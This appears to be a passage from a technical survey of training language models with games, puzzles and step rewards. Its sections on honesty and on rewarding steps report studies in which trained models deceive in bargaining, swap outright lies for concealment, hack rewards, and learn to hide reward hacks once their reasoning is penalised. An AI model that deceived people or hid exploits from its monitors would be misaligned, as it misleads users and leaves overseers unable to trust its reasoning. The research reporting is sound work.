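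Another remedy is a drift penalty like GRPO's, but with a reference policy that the developer updates during training. Savcı found that a badly outdated reference can ruin training. When the reference was reset every 200 updates, 10 of 40 runs collapsed, but none of 40 collapsed when it was a running average with the same average delay. The remedies helped only in games where ordinary self-play kept cycling through the same strategies.

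Self-play can also stop producing a useful training signal. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so every result and every advantage is 0. Liu and colleagues saw their gains level off in long training runs. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play training of language models often collapses after early gains.

A program with superhuman strength can still have weaknesses that opponents can exploit. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. These opponents didn't play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the same strategy and win with it, and the weakness persisted after further training designed to remove it.

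In small games, a developer can compute exploitability exactly and reward the model for keeping it low. Nie and colleagues did this with games written as tables of payoffs, training only on tables with two or three moves per player. On tables with five moves per player, the share of games in which the best of four answers was close to an equilibrium rose from 2% to an average of 37%, with individual runs ranging from 14% to 58%. Fine-tuning on a solver's answers worked better, at 61%. In larger games, where this is impractical, a developer can instead train a new opponent to beat the finished model. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) points out that training on payoffs alone can raise a model's winnings and leave it more exploitable, so higher winnings don't replace such a test.

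### What else does winning teach?

Kuhn poker rewards bluffing. Each player puts in one chip and gets a jack, a queen or a king. A player with the jack always has the lower card, so giving up costs one chip. If this player bets a second chip, the bluff wins one chip when the opponent folds and loses two when the opponent calls. With x as the chance of a fold, the bluff earns on average

x − 2(1 − x) = 3x − 2

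In Kuhn poker, a player with the lowest card loses one chip by checking and then folding to any bet. If the player bets instead, they win one chip when the opponent folds and lose two when the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability x, betting earns 3x − 2 chips on average, which is better than losing one chip whenever x is more than 1/3. A model trained on results will therefore learn to bluff against anyone who folds too often. Poker's rules allow bluffing and everyone expects it, so a bluff isn't a lie. In a negotiation, though, a model can gain by making false statements.

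Neither SPIRAL nor MARSHAL measured honesty. SPIRAL's tests included a game called Truth and Deception, in which one player knows a fact and tries to mislead the other. The model's win rate rose from 49.6% to 84.0%, but this figure doesn't separate skill at misleading from skill at spotting deception. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for its profits moved from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion, which may or may not be honest.

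*Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty during bargaining. A buyer and a seller exchange messages and offers, and each has a private price limit. If the seller won't go below $1 and the buyer won't go above $2, a deal at $1.50 gains each of them 50 cents. Without a deal, both get nothing, so the game isn't zero-sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with its share of the gain as the only reward, and another language model rated its honesty from 0 to 4.

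Training only the seller lowered its honesty by up to 0.72 points, and training only the buyer lowered the buyer's honesty by 0.35. When one model learned both roles through self-play, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43, depending on the training method. The two copies also closed fewer deals, and in some conditions lost up to 14% of the total gain available. A zero-sum game can't show this kind of loss, because the two players' payoffs always add up to zero.

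The judge that gave the honesty scores may have counted hard bargaining as dishonesty. In one printed example, the messages before and after self-play training are almost identical, and only the offers are more aggressive. But trained buyers do seem to have gained from their messages, because their price advantage almost disappeared when the researchers removed them.

He and colleagues tested honesty outside the game. They used AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product:

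| Stage of training | Truthful | Partly lies | States falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After SFT on winning games | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of RL | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps of RL | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

RL made outright falsehoods less common, but concealment and evasion took their place, and the share of truthful answers didn't change significantly. The same shift happened in the games, where hidden players told fewer lies that the game record could disprove, but the share of their speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% before RL to 40% after 240 steps. Rewarding a model for winning can discourage lies that opponents can catch. A test that counts only false statements would have recorded this shift as an improvement in honesty.

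However, this run used a fixed opponent, so it doesn't show the effects of self-play. No published study appears to have trained a language model through self-play and then measured its honesty in ordinary conversation. The experiment would be easy to run, since AI-LieDar exists and Liu and colleagues have released their training code. A useful version would train one model on poker and negotiation and another on tic-tac-toe, which involves no bluffing, then compare their honesty.

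The rewards would probably matter as much as the game. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models that could either attempt a problem honestly or bluff for a smaller reward. In one experiment, a bluff earned 81% of the reward for a valid attempt. The model had already trained with more generous rewards for honest attempts, and by then 87% to 92% of its attempts in the mixed groups were valid, so honest attempts earned more on average than bluffs. Bluffs rose to about 8% of its answers on the unsolvable problems and then fell below 2%. In poker, greater skill wouldn't remove the reason to bluff, because a player with a jack can't win by being honest.

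## Producing enough different games and tasks

SPIRAL trained on only three games, and a model can exhaust a set that small. *GameSmith*, which has language models write new games, reran SPIRAL's recipe on four models. Draws rose from 7–13% of games at the start of self-play to 25–31% after 200 steps. If every game ended in a draw, self-play would provide no training signal. On GameSmith's larger collection, draws stayed between 3% and 15%.

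### What counts as a different game

A developer can vary tic-tac-toe by changing its notation, such as by using different marks or transposing the board, which alters the text but not the game. They can also change the board's size, for example to 5 × 5, or change a rule, for example by banning an opening move in the centre. Adding a new mechanic, such as capturing an opponent's mark by placing your own on either side of it, changes what the players have to think about.

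*GameSmith* groups all versions of one game into a *family*. Its collection has 29 families and 336 variants, of which 86 change a rule, 77 change the size and 173 change only the notation. The number of families is a better guide to variety than the number of variants, because more than half of the variants are the same games written differently and some rule changes rarely affect the result. When the researchers replayed the same moves under the old and new rules, the result changed in 2% to 100% of games, depending on the rule change, with a median of 63%.

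New notation can still be useful, because a language model has to learn that the notation doesn't matter. The researchers estimated how much the model's average results varied between notations of the same game. This variance fell from 0.70 at step 15 to 0.50 at step 30 and then stopped falling, although a perfectly consistent player would have a variance of zero.

### Writing games and checking them

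When a model writes a whole game, the code may score the game wrongly or reveal the opponent's cards. GameSmith reduces these risks with three fixed templates for placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards, and trading resources. The template's code assigns the reward and shows each player only what that player is allowed to see. A new game supplies only a few functions. For example, a card game needs only the rules text and a function that ranks hands. In one such game, the hand with the higher sum modulo a fixed number wins. With a modulus of 7, a 1 and a 2 (sum 3) beat a 5 and a 4 (sum 9, which becomes 2).

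One instance of GPT-5, the designer, writes the rules in English, and another, the engineer, writes the functions. If a game fails a test, the engineer receives the test's output and tries again, up to five times.

Most of the tests use *paired replay*. A program starts two versions of a game from the same random seed, makes the same moves in both and compares the results. The results must be identical if the versions differ only in notation, and at least one must change if a rule differs. To test for leaks, the program replaces one player's hidden cards and confirms that the opponent sees the same text until the cards are revealed.

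These tests can't establish that the code follows the designer's rules, so a model from a different family, Qwen3-32B, implements the same rules without seeing the first version. The two versions must agree on 60 paired replays. The researchers planted 30 faults in the three SPIRAL games to find out what the tests catch. The tests caught all 30, but only the comparison with the second implementation exposed code that swapped the winner and the loser, because a game with that fault still ends properly, has one winner and one loser, and behaves the same in every notation.

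Two implementations can contain the same misreading, so the researchers also checked ten games against their rules by hand. Eight matched exactly. One had an extra condition for ending the game, and another rounded scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

A game can also match its rules and still be useless. In an early trading game, every available swap left at least one side with less value. Random players traded anyway, so the game passed the first tests, but players who tried to raise their scores never traded and always drew. The researchers added a test with score-maximising bots to catch this.

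The designer proposed 80 games, and the engineer implemented 76. Of these, 75 passed the replay tests, but only 26 entered the collection. The researchers list ten rejections, which leaves most of the drop from 75 to 26 unexplained.

### A baseline for games that are seldom played

SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline for each game and seat, so with hundreds of variants, each baseline gets few results. If a baseline starts at zero and moves 5% of the way towards each new result, it covers only 23% of the distance to the true average in five games. The model will also have changed by the next time it plays that variant.

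*GameSmith* replaces this with a *shrinkage* baseline, which combines recent results with a prediction:

b = (K'·batch mean + κ·prior) / (K' + κ)

At each step, the model plays every sampled game five times. For each attempt, the batch mean is the average result of the other four from the same seat, so K' is 4. The prior is a prediction from earlier steps, based on the seat and the game's rule and size settings. It exists even for combinations of settings the model has never played. The researchers set κ, the number of results the prior counts as, to 4.

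Suppose the first player won three of the other four attempts and lost one, so the batch mean is 0.5, and the prior predicts 0.1. The baseline is (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1)/8 = 0.3. A win then has an advantage of 0.7, and a loss has an advantage of −1.3. The full method, CRAB, also subtracts half of an estimate of how good the position was, so that a win from a bad position counts for more.

The baseline's average squared error is

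w²·σ²/K' + (1 − w)²·τ², where w = K'/(K' + κ)

Here σ² is the variance of a single result and τ² is the average squared error of the prior. The error is lowest when κ = σ²/τ². On one frozen version of the model, σ² was 0.92 and τ² was 0.12, so the formula predicts an error of about 0.09 at κ = 4. The measured error was 0.096, compared with 0.240 for the batch mean alone and 0.129 for the prior alone. The average squared advantage is this error plus the variance of a single result, 0.92, so it falls by about 12%, from 1.16 with the batch mean to 1.02 with the combined baseline.

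### What more games added

GameSmith's training has two stages. Qwen3-32B first plays the games against itself, and a smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then improves through self-play. These are average scores on 13 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning:

| Model | Untrained | Imitation, non-game problems | Imitation, three SPIRAL games | Imitation, 29 families | 29 families, then self-play |
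|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The three imitation columns use the same teacher and the same amount of text. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating the teacher on SPIRAL's games alone raised the score by 15.1 points, and using the wider collection added another 1.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model's reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the moves, the score fell to 28.8 because the model learned to answer immediately.

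The wider collection still beat the three games on every model, by 1.9 to 5.2 points. It also beat non-game problems on three of the four models, but fell 5.8 points behind them on Mistral-Nemo. SPIRAL's games left that model slightly worse than before. The non-game set had the benefit of answer keys, which the researchers used to keep only correct solutions, and 43% of it was competition mathematics.

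Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. With SPIRAL's baseline in place of CRAB, Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 62.7 on the same games, and two of the other models got slightly worse. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the shrinkage and the position estimates, because CRAB includes both. The researchers also picked one checkpoint from each self-play run but always used the final one for imitation, which favours self-play. The gain for Qwen3-4B-Base is probably real, since every checkpoint they tested was above the starting score, but GLM's 0.3 points may not be. A self-play run took about 760 GPU-hours on average, while an imitation run took about 23.

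The clearest evidence that variety helps comes from changing the number of families while keeping the number of recorded games fixed. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 59.1 after imitation on 4 families and 63.5 on 23, and the largest gain came between 4 and 8. More recordings of the same games helped much less. With all 29 families, the score reached 62.3 at about 1,000 recordings and then levelled off.

### Puzzle generators

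Puzzles are easier to produce than games because they don't need an opponent. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators, each with its own checker, for algebra, logic, graphs, puzzles and other subjects. Settings control the difficulty, structure and wording of the problems, but a person still has to write a generator for each new kind of problem. *TRON* (2026) applies the same idea to images, with 520 environments. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses such collections for supervised training.

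When a task has adjustable difficulty, its problems can be made harder as the model improves. In one experiment, a model learned to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and getting longer ones once its success rate passed 70%. It learned faster and finished with a higher score than a model that practised on all lengths from the start.

An unlimited supply of problems doesn't guarantee large gains. Training on the mathematics generators raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 48.5% to 58.2% on the MATH benchmark, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both models gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error.

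Training on one category also raised Qwen's scores in others. Its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 45.6% after training on games, and its geometry score rose from 0.8% to 23.2% after training on algorithms. A model that could already solve nearly half of the problems in MATH should have scored above 0.8% in geometry, so part of these gains may come from learning how to present an answer.

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *ReSyn*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the generators. They gave it about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", and asked for eight environments per keyword. Each environment creates problems at five levels of difficulty and checks the answers. Claude then reviewed the code and attempted the problems, and the researchers discarded any environment where its success rate didn't clearly fall as the difficulty rose. They kept 418 environments, about half. Because the same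 model wrote and reviewed the code, this review protects less against misreadings than GameSmith's second implementation does.

After training on 16,000 ReSyn problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. BBH isn't a fully independent test, because some of ReSyn's keywords came from a model that was shown BBH problems. On a harder successor to BBH, the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving the most common answer to each task would score 13.1%.

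The benefit of checkers seems to come mostly from running code. When Claude wrote code that computed the answers, the BBH score was 74.9%, almost the same as with checkers, but when Claude worked out the answers in text, it was 68.8%. The researchers had expected checkers to work better than answer keys, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

ReSyn also provides a test of variety at a fixed total of about 16,000 problems:

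| Environments | Problems from each | BBH score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2% |

In ReSyn, the largest collection of environments gave the best score, but 25 environments beat 100, so the choice of environments or random variation between training runs can move the score by at least a point. Most of the benefit in GameSmith came from the first few extra families, whereas ReSyn shows no benefit from going from 25 environments to 100. Variety helped in both experiments, but the results differ on how much a developer needs.

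### A model that writes its own problems

ReSyn built its environments before training began, but *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model keep writing new problems as it trained. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds one, and chooses 5 as the input. Python runs the program and gets 11. The model may then have to predict the output, find an input that produces 11, or write a program that fits several examples. Python checks the answer by running code, so any input that produces 11 is correct. The system also runs each new program twice and accepts it only if the results match.

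The model earns a reward for writing a problem as well as for solving one. If it solves the problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the writing reward is 1 − s, or zero if it always or never succeeds. This formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the model ever solves, although the researchers describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem solved one time in eight earns 0.875, while one solved half the time earns only 0.5, even though problems solved about half the time affect training most. A long and tedious calculation could earn a high reward but improve the model little.

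Absolute Zero used no problems written by people, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1 and its programming score from 56.6 to 61.6. The overall average was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best rival, ORZ, which trained on 57,000 mathematics examples. But ORZ started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 when it started from the same model. Problems written by the model were competitive with human ones, but these results don't show that they were better.

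Further tests on the plain model suggest that varied problems mattered more than training the model to write them. Without that training, the score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell to 43.8 when the model no longer saw earlier problems that its new ones should differ from, and to 43.3 when every problem asked for an output.

A version trained from Llama-3.1-8B produced a reasoning trace about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues cite this trace as a reason to keep such systems under human oversight.

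### What votes in a guessing game measure

Summaries and stories have no answer that Python can check. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to create a checkable answer with SpyRL, a method based on the party game *Who Is the Spy?* Five copies of a model summarise the same report, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text hidden. Each copy then reads all five summaries and votes for the likely spy. *Vision-Zero* (2025) used a similar game with images.

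A program knows who the spy is, so it can check each vote and reward the correct ones. The rewards for the summaries work differently, because they depend on how many votes each player receives, whether or not those votes are correct. With both of the method's weights set to 1, the rewards are

spy: −(u − c)

other players: (u − c)/4 − (v − c)

where u is the number of votes for the spy, c is the average number of votes for the other four players, and v is the player's own number.

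Suppose the spy gets three votes and an innocent player gets two, so c is 0.5. The spy's reward is −2.5, the accused innocent's is −0.875, and the other three get +1.125 each. The program penalises the accused innocent even though it has a record of who the spy is. The paper's abstract describes the votes as providing "fully verifiable rewards", but a comment in its algorithm calls the writers' rewards "non-verifiable".

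The reward for writing is therefore a model's judgement, as in training on preferences, but this judge trains on a question with a known answer: which text came from an incomplete source. That is close to asking which summary leaves out something important, but it is less closely linked to the quality of a story, since a good story can ignore part of its prompt.

To test the link between votes and text quality, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the texts from 100 games of each kind. Players with more votes tended to have lower-ranked texts. But we would expect this even if votes measured only missing information, because spies work from damaged prompts and should write worse and attract more votes. A better test would compare votes and quality among the innocent players only.

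There is stronger evidence that the training improved the stories. In a blind comparison, ten PhD students preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another. Some of this preference may be due to a learned style, because the training instructions asked for features such as a turning point and fresh imagery.

The researchers also trained a model on scores that GPT-4o gave using a list of criteria. GPT-4o then chose SpyRL's stories over that model's in 48% to 49% of comparisons, roughly a tie. SpyRL avoided about $900 in scoring costs, but it trained for 100 steps, while the other model trained for only 50.

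As in SPIRAL, the unequal roles needed separate baselines. In a version of the game where players write and solve mathematics problems, removing the separate baselines lowered the average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 50.4 to 37.5, below the untrained model's 41.4. The voters also had to keep learning. When the researchers stopped training them, the model's MATH-500 score levelled off at about 72%, compared with 79.5% for the full method. The researchers attribute this to the voters no longer being able to tell the improving answers apart.

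## Rewarding steps as well as results

More games and puzzles give a model more results to learn from, but a result is still weak evidence of whether each step behind it was good. As in the stone game, a win doesn't show which move earned it, and bad reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same credit as good reasoning. Playing many games helps identify bad moves, because blunders occur more often in losses than in wins, but it doesn't help identify bad reasoning that reaches the right answer as often as good reasoning does.

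### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of problem from REASONING GYM, then measured two properties of the model's reasoning traces.

The first is *causal importance* (CIR). A program cuts the trace off after each token and makes the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its original answer after k tokens, and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens. Then

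CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum covers every cut-off point. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that has settled on its answer before it starts writing has a CIR of 0.

The second property is *sufficiency* (SR). A program deletes the answer from the trace and shows the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if that model gives the same answer both times. This tests only whether the reasoning is complete enough to follow, so a clear argument for a wrong answer would pass.

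Training generally improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference to the answer. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need written reasoning for these tasks, and trained other copies to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned scored about 5 percentage points lower on average than the copies that answered directly. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. A low CIR is therefore not always a defect in the model, but it is a problem for anyone reading the trace to find out how the model got its answer.

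One remedy was to fine-tune the model on a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before RL. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 traces raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and the final SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Larger sets of traces also raised accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

The other remedy, which needs no expert traces, is to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both without lowering accuracy. The added reward didn't reliably help on tasks the model almost never solved, because it contains no information about how to solve them.

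A model could raise either score without reasoning better. It could raise its SR by repeating the question in its reasoning. The researchers therefore also ran a stricter test that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. That test wouldn't detect a model that raises its CIR by answering badly whenever its reasoning is cut short.

### Scoring every chess move

A chess engine can grade a move without waiting for the end of the game. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used this to compare two rewards on about 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. The first was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The second was the probability of winning after the move, as estimated by a chess network that solves 95.4% of such puzzles by itself. Each attempt was a single move with its reasoning, so no move could be rewarded for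 the quality of another.

The 0-or-1 reward failed completely for two of the three models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Unanimous groups are a likely reason, because when no attempt finds the best move, a 0-or-1 reward gives a decent move and a blunder the same score. Win probabilities distinguish the two, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so trivial differences can carry as much weight as decisive ones. In a group of two moves worth 0.50 and 0.52, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for moves worth 0.10 and 0.90.

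Training with the win-probability reward also beat SFT on the best moves, but every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles. Chess models rated 1800 solve 66.5%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 before RL didn't raise the plateau, and it lowered Llama's score.

Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models had too little chess knowledge for RL to build on. They gave six untrained models a position and up to five moves, and none ever wrote the resulting position correctly. The best score for choosing the better of two moves was 53.7%, barely above guessing.

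Language models later passed this plateau. QUEEN, which has a chess network built in, reached an estimated rating of 2,697. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same win-probability reward to train newer models to ratings of about 1,700. Those models found the best move in 53% to 55% of positions. That may be less of an advance than it appears, because a puzzle can require several moves, and a model that finds 54% of single moves would solve only about 29% of two-move puzzles if its errors were independent.

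### Step rewards that cancel out

When an attempt is a whole game, a developer might add the engine's score to the reward after every move, but this can make it worthwhile to delay a win. Suppose the model can deliver checkmate now and earn 1, or first make ten aimless moves, with the engine rating its winning chances at 0.95 after each. Those moves earn an extra 9.5, so the best policy is to put off winning for as long as possible. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer attempts and delayed endings. In the 1990s, a program that was learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop so that it could keep collecting them.

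Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids this. The developer chooses a *potential* Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward for each step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and γ = 1 means no discounting. Moving away from the goal now costs as much as moving towards it earned, so a loop brings in nothing.

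Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is the engine's estimate of the model's chance of winning each time it is about to move. The estimate starts at 0.5, and the model wins in three moves:

| Move | Φ before | Φ after | Added reward | Game result | Total for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | – | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | – | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 (game over) | −0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |

The added rewards come to

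(0.7 − 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.7) + (0 − 0.4) = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

The 0.7 and the 0.4 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two endpoints remain. The additions also total −0.5 for every other game from this position, regardless of its length or moves. A win is now worth 0.5 and a loss −0.5, the same gap as before, so the best policy without the additions is still the best with them. This holds even if the engine's estimates are wrong, although wrong estimates can slow learning.

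The potential has to be zero at the end of every attempt, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. If a game hit a move limit and the program left Φ at 0.9, the model would get most of the credit for a win it never achieved. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best unless the developer knows more about the task.

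Shaping has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which gives each attempt one total reward. All attempts in a group start from the same position, so shaping adds the same −0.5 to each total, and the baseline removes it. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a potential that isn't zero at the end, so the step rewards add up to a single bonus for the finished response. This bonus affects training, but it can also change which response scores best.

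To benefit from shaping, a developer has to give each move its own credit. If each move is credited with the sum of the rewards from that point on, the second move in the table gets −0.3 + 0.6 = +0.3. That equals the final result minus the engine's estimate before the move, 1 − 0.7, so shaping acts as a separate baseline for each position. This reduces noise, but the second move still gets positive credit even though it hurt the model's chances. If each move gets only its own reward, the second move gets −0.3, as it should. But then the engine's estimates no longer cancel out, so any error in them directly affects what the model learns.

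*SHAPE* (2026) applies the idea to written reasoning. Its potential represents how close a partial trace is to a solution, and its discount depends on length to discourage long passages that make little progress. No engine can grade a partial trace, so the potential has to be an estimate, and a developer may want to update it as the model changes. *Length Value Model* (2026) advises against this because the usual guarantee no longer applies directly, while *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that the guarantee survives such changes. The cancellation suggests that, for the guarantee to survive, the program must use the same number for a state when the model enters it and when the model leaves it.

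### Checking the claims in the reasoning

Reward shaping gives credit for progress, but it doesn't check whether the written reasoning is true. Kim and colleagues' method, *verifiable process supervision* (VPS), uses a program to check this. They first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 chess analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis compares three candidate moves and lists what each one captures, whether it gives check or mate, the probable continuation, and the resulting win rate. This stage trains the models to put their claims where a program can find them.

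During RL, the program extracts each claim and compares it with the rules of chess or with Stockfish's analysis. A claim about a capture is right or wrong. A stated win rate gets full credit within a tolerance and gradually less outside it. The total reward is

R = format + accuracy + λ × Σ w_k·r_k

where accuracy is the win-probability score for the chosen move, r_k is the score for claims of type k, w_k is the weight of that type, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts.

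The weights shift towards the types of claim the model does worst on. The program keeps a running average score for each type and makes its weight proportional to e^((1 − average)/T), where T controls how sharply the weights differ. If T is 0.5 and two types average 0.9 and 0.4, their weights are 27% and 73%. The program also sets a minimum weight so that it doesn't ignore any type.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in stated win rates | Chosen move has the highest stated win rate |
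|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SFT only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT then outcome-only GRPO | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SFT only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SFT then outcome-only GRPO | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, VPS | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

Outcome-only training more than doubled the share of best moves but badly damaged the analysis. The Llama model's win rates were off by an average of 73 points, which is worse than always writing "50%", since that could never be off by more than 50. In more than two thirds of positions, the model didn't choose the move that its own analysis rated highest. Qwen3-8B also began to repeat candidates, and the number of different moves it considered fell from 2.20 to 1.65 per position, compared with close to three with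 VPS.

VPS rewarded the model for accurate claims, so we would expect its claims to become more accurate. Scores from three language-model judges that played no part in the training are more independent evidence. The judges used a scale of 1 to 5 to compare VPS with outcome-only training at nearly equal move accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, VPS scored 3.42 and outcome-only training scored 2.58. With the Llama model, the scores were 3.27 and 2.27. However, the outcome-only models in this comparison had skipped the SFT stage, so some of the difference may come from the analyses used in that stage.

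Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. After SFT and outcome-only GRPO, 76.0% of final answers were right, but only 65.8% of the written calculations were, and the final answer matched the reasoning's conclusion 62.1% of the time. With VPS, final-answer accuracy was almost the same, at 76.3%, but 90.5% of the calculations were right and the final answer matched the reasoning's conclusion 88.9% of the time.

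Far more of the arithmetic was right, yet the model solved almost no additional problems. One explanation is that the answer never depended much on the written calculations, which would fit Yu and colleagues' findings. If so, VPS may have taught the models to write accurate calculations while they still chose their answers in some other way. Kim and colleagues didn't test for this, but it would be easy to do by cutting the VPS traces short and asking for the answer, as Yu and colleagues did.

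When rewards are added together, the model may also learn the easy part and neglect the rest. In *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), an early reward for a chess model added points for a legal move to points for a good one. The model learned to collect the points for legality, and the quality of its moves got worse. The replacement reward gave points only for legal moves. An illegal move or a false claim of checkmate scored −1, and any other legal move that didn't give mate scored e^(−loss/120), where the loss is in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses a pawn scores 0.43. After training with this reward, the model's share of legal moves rose from 38% to 52%, and its false claims of checkmate fell from 28 in 100 positions to none.

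### Penalising what the model admits

VPS compares claims with facts about the board. Scoring what a model writes about its own behaviour is much riskier, as an accident at Google showed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related terms, used to measure open discussion of shortcuts, appeared 61% less often. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of hacking, every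 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

Suppose two attempts exploit the same faulty checker and each earns a reward of 1, but one loses 0.5 for mentioning the exploit in its reasoning. If GRPO compares only these two, it gives that attempt an advantage of −1 and the other +1. Because both attempts used the exploit, this comparison does nothing to discourage it. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model discussed its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them.

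### When to reward steps

If a model already solves a fair share of its problems and nobody will rely on its explanations, the developer can skip step rewards. They added less than half a percentage point to accuracy in each of Kim and colleagues' main comparisons. Step rewards also require a format for the steps, a program to extract the claims and a source of correct values.

Scores for individual moves are most useful when a reliable engine exists and success is so rare that every attempt in most groups fails. For whole games, these scores should take the form of a potential. Rewards for written claims are worthwhile when people will read the reasoning or train other models on it, provided a program can check each claim against something outside the text. The developer should give these rewards, like preference scores, only to attempts that pass the basic checks.

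The reward should not depend on what the model says about what it is doing, such as a remark that the tests look easy to fool. Such remarks are often the easiest way to find a fault in the checker. When developers find a fault, they should fix the checker and rerun the affected attempts. This removes the reward for exploiting the fault without teaching the model to hide the exploit.

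## Testing whether the gains carry over to other reasoning

Suppose a developer trains a model on the stone game, and its score on a mathematics test rises from 40% to 50%. The model may have learned to think ahead in a way that also helps with mathematics, but there are at least five other possible explanations. It may have learned to put its final answer where the marking program looks for it. It may write longer answers, which give it more room for working. The first score may have been too low because the developer used an unsuitable prompt. The model may have seen the test questions before, and training may have made the answers easier to recall. Finally, almost any reward might have raised the score.

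### Rewards that carry no information

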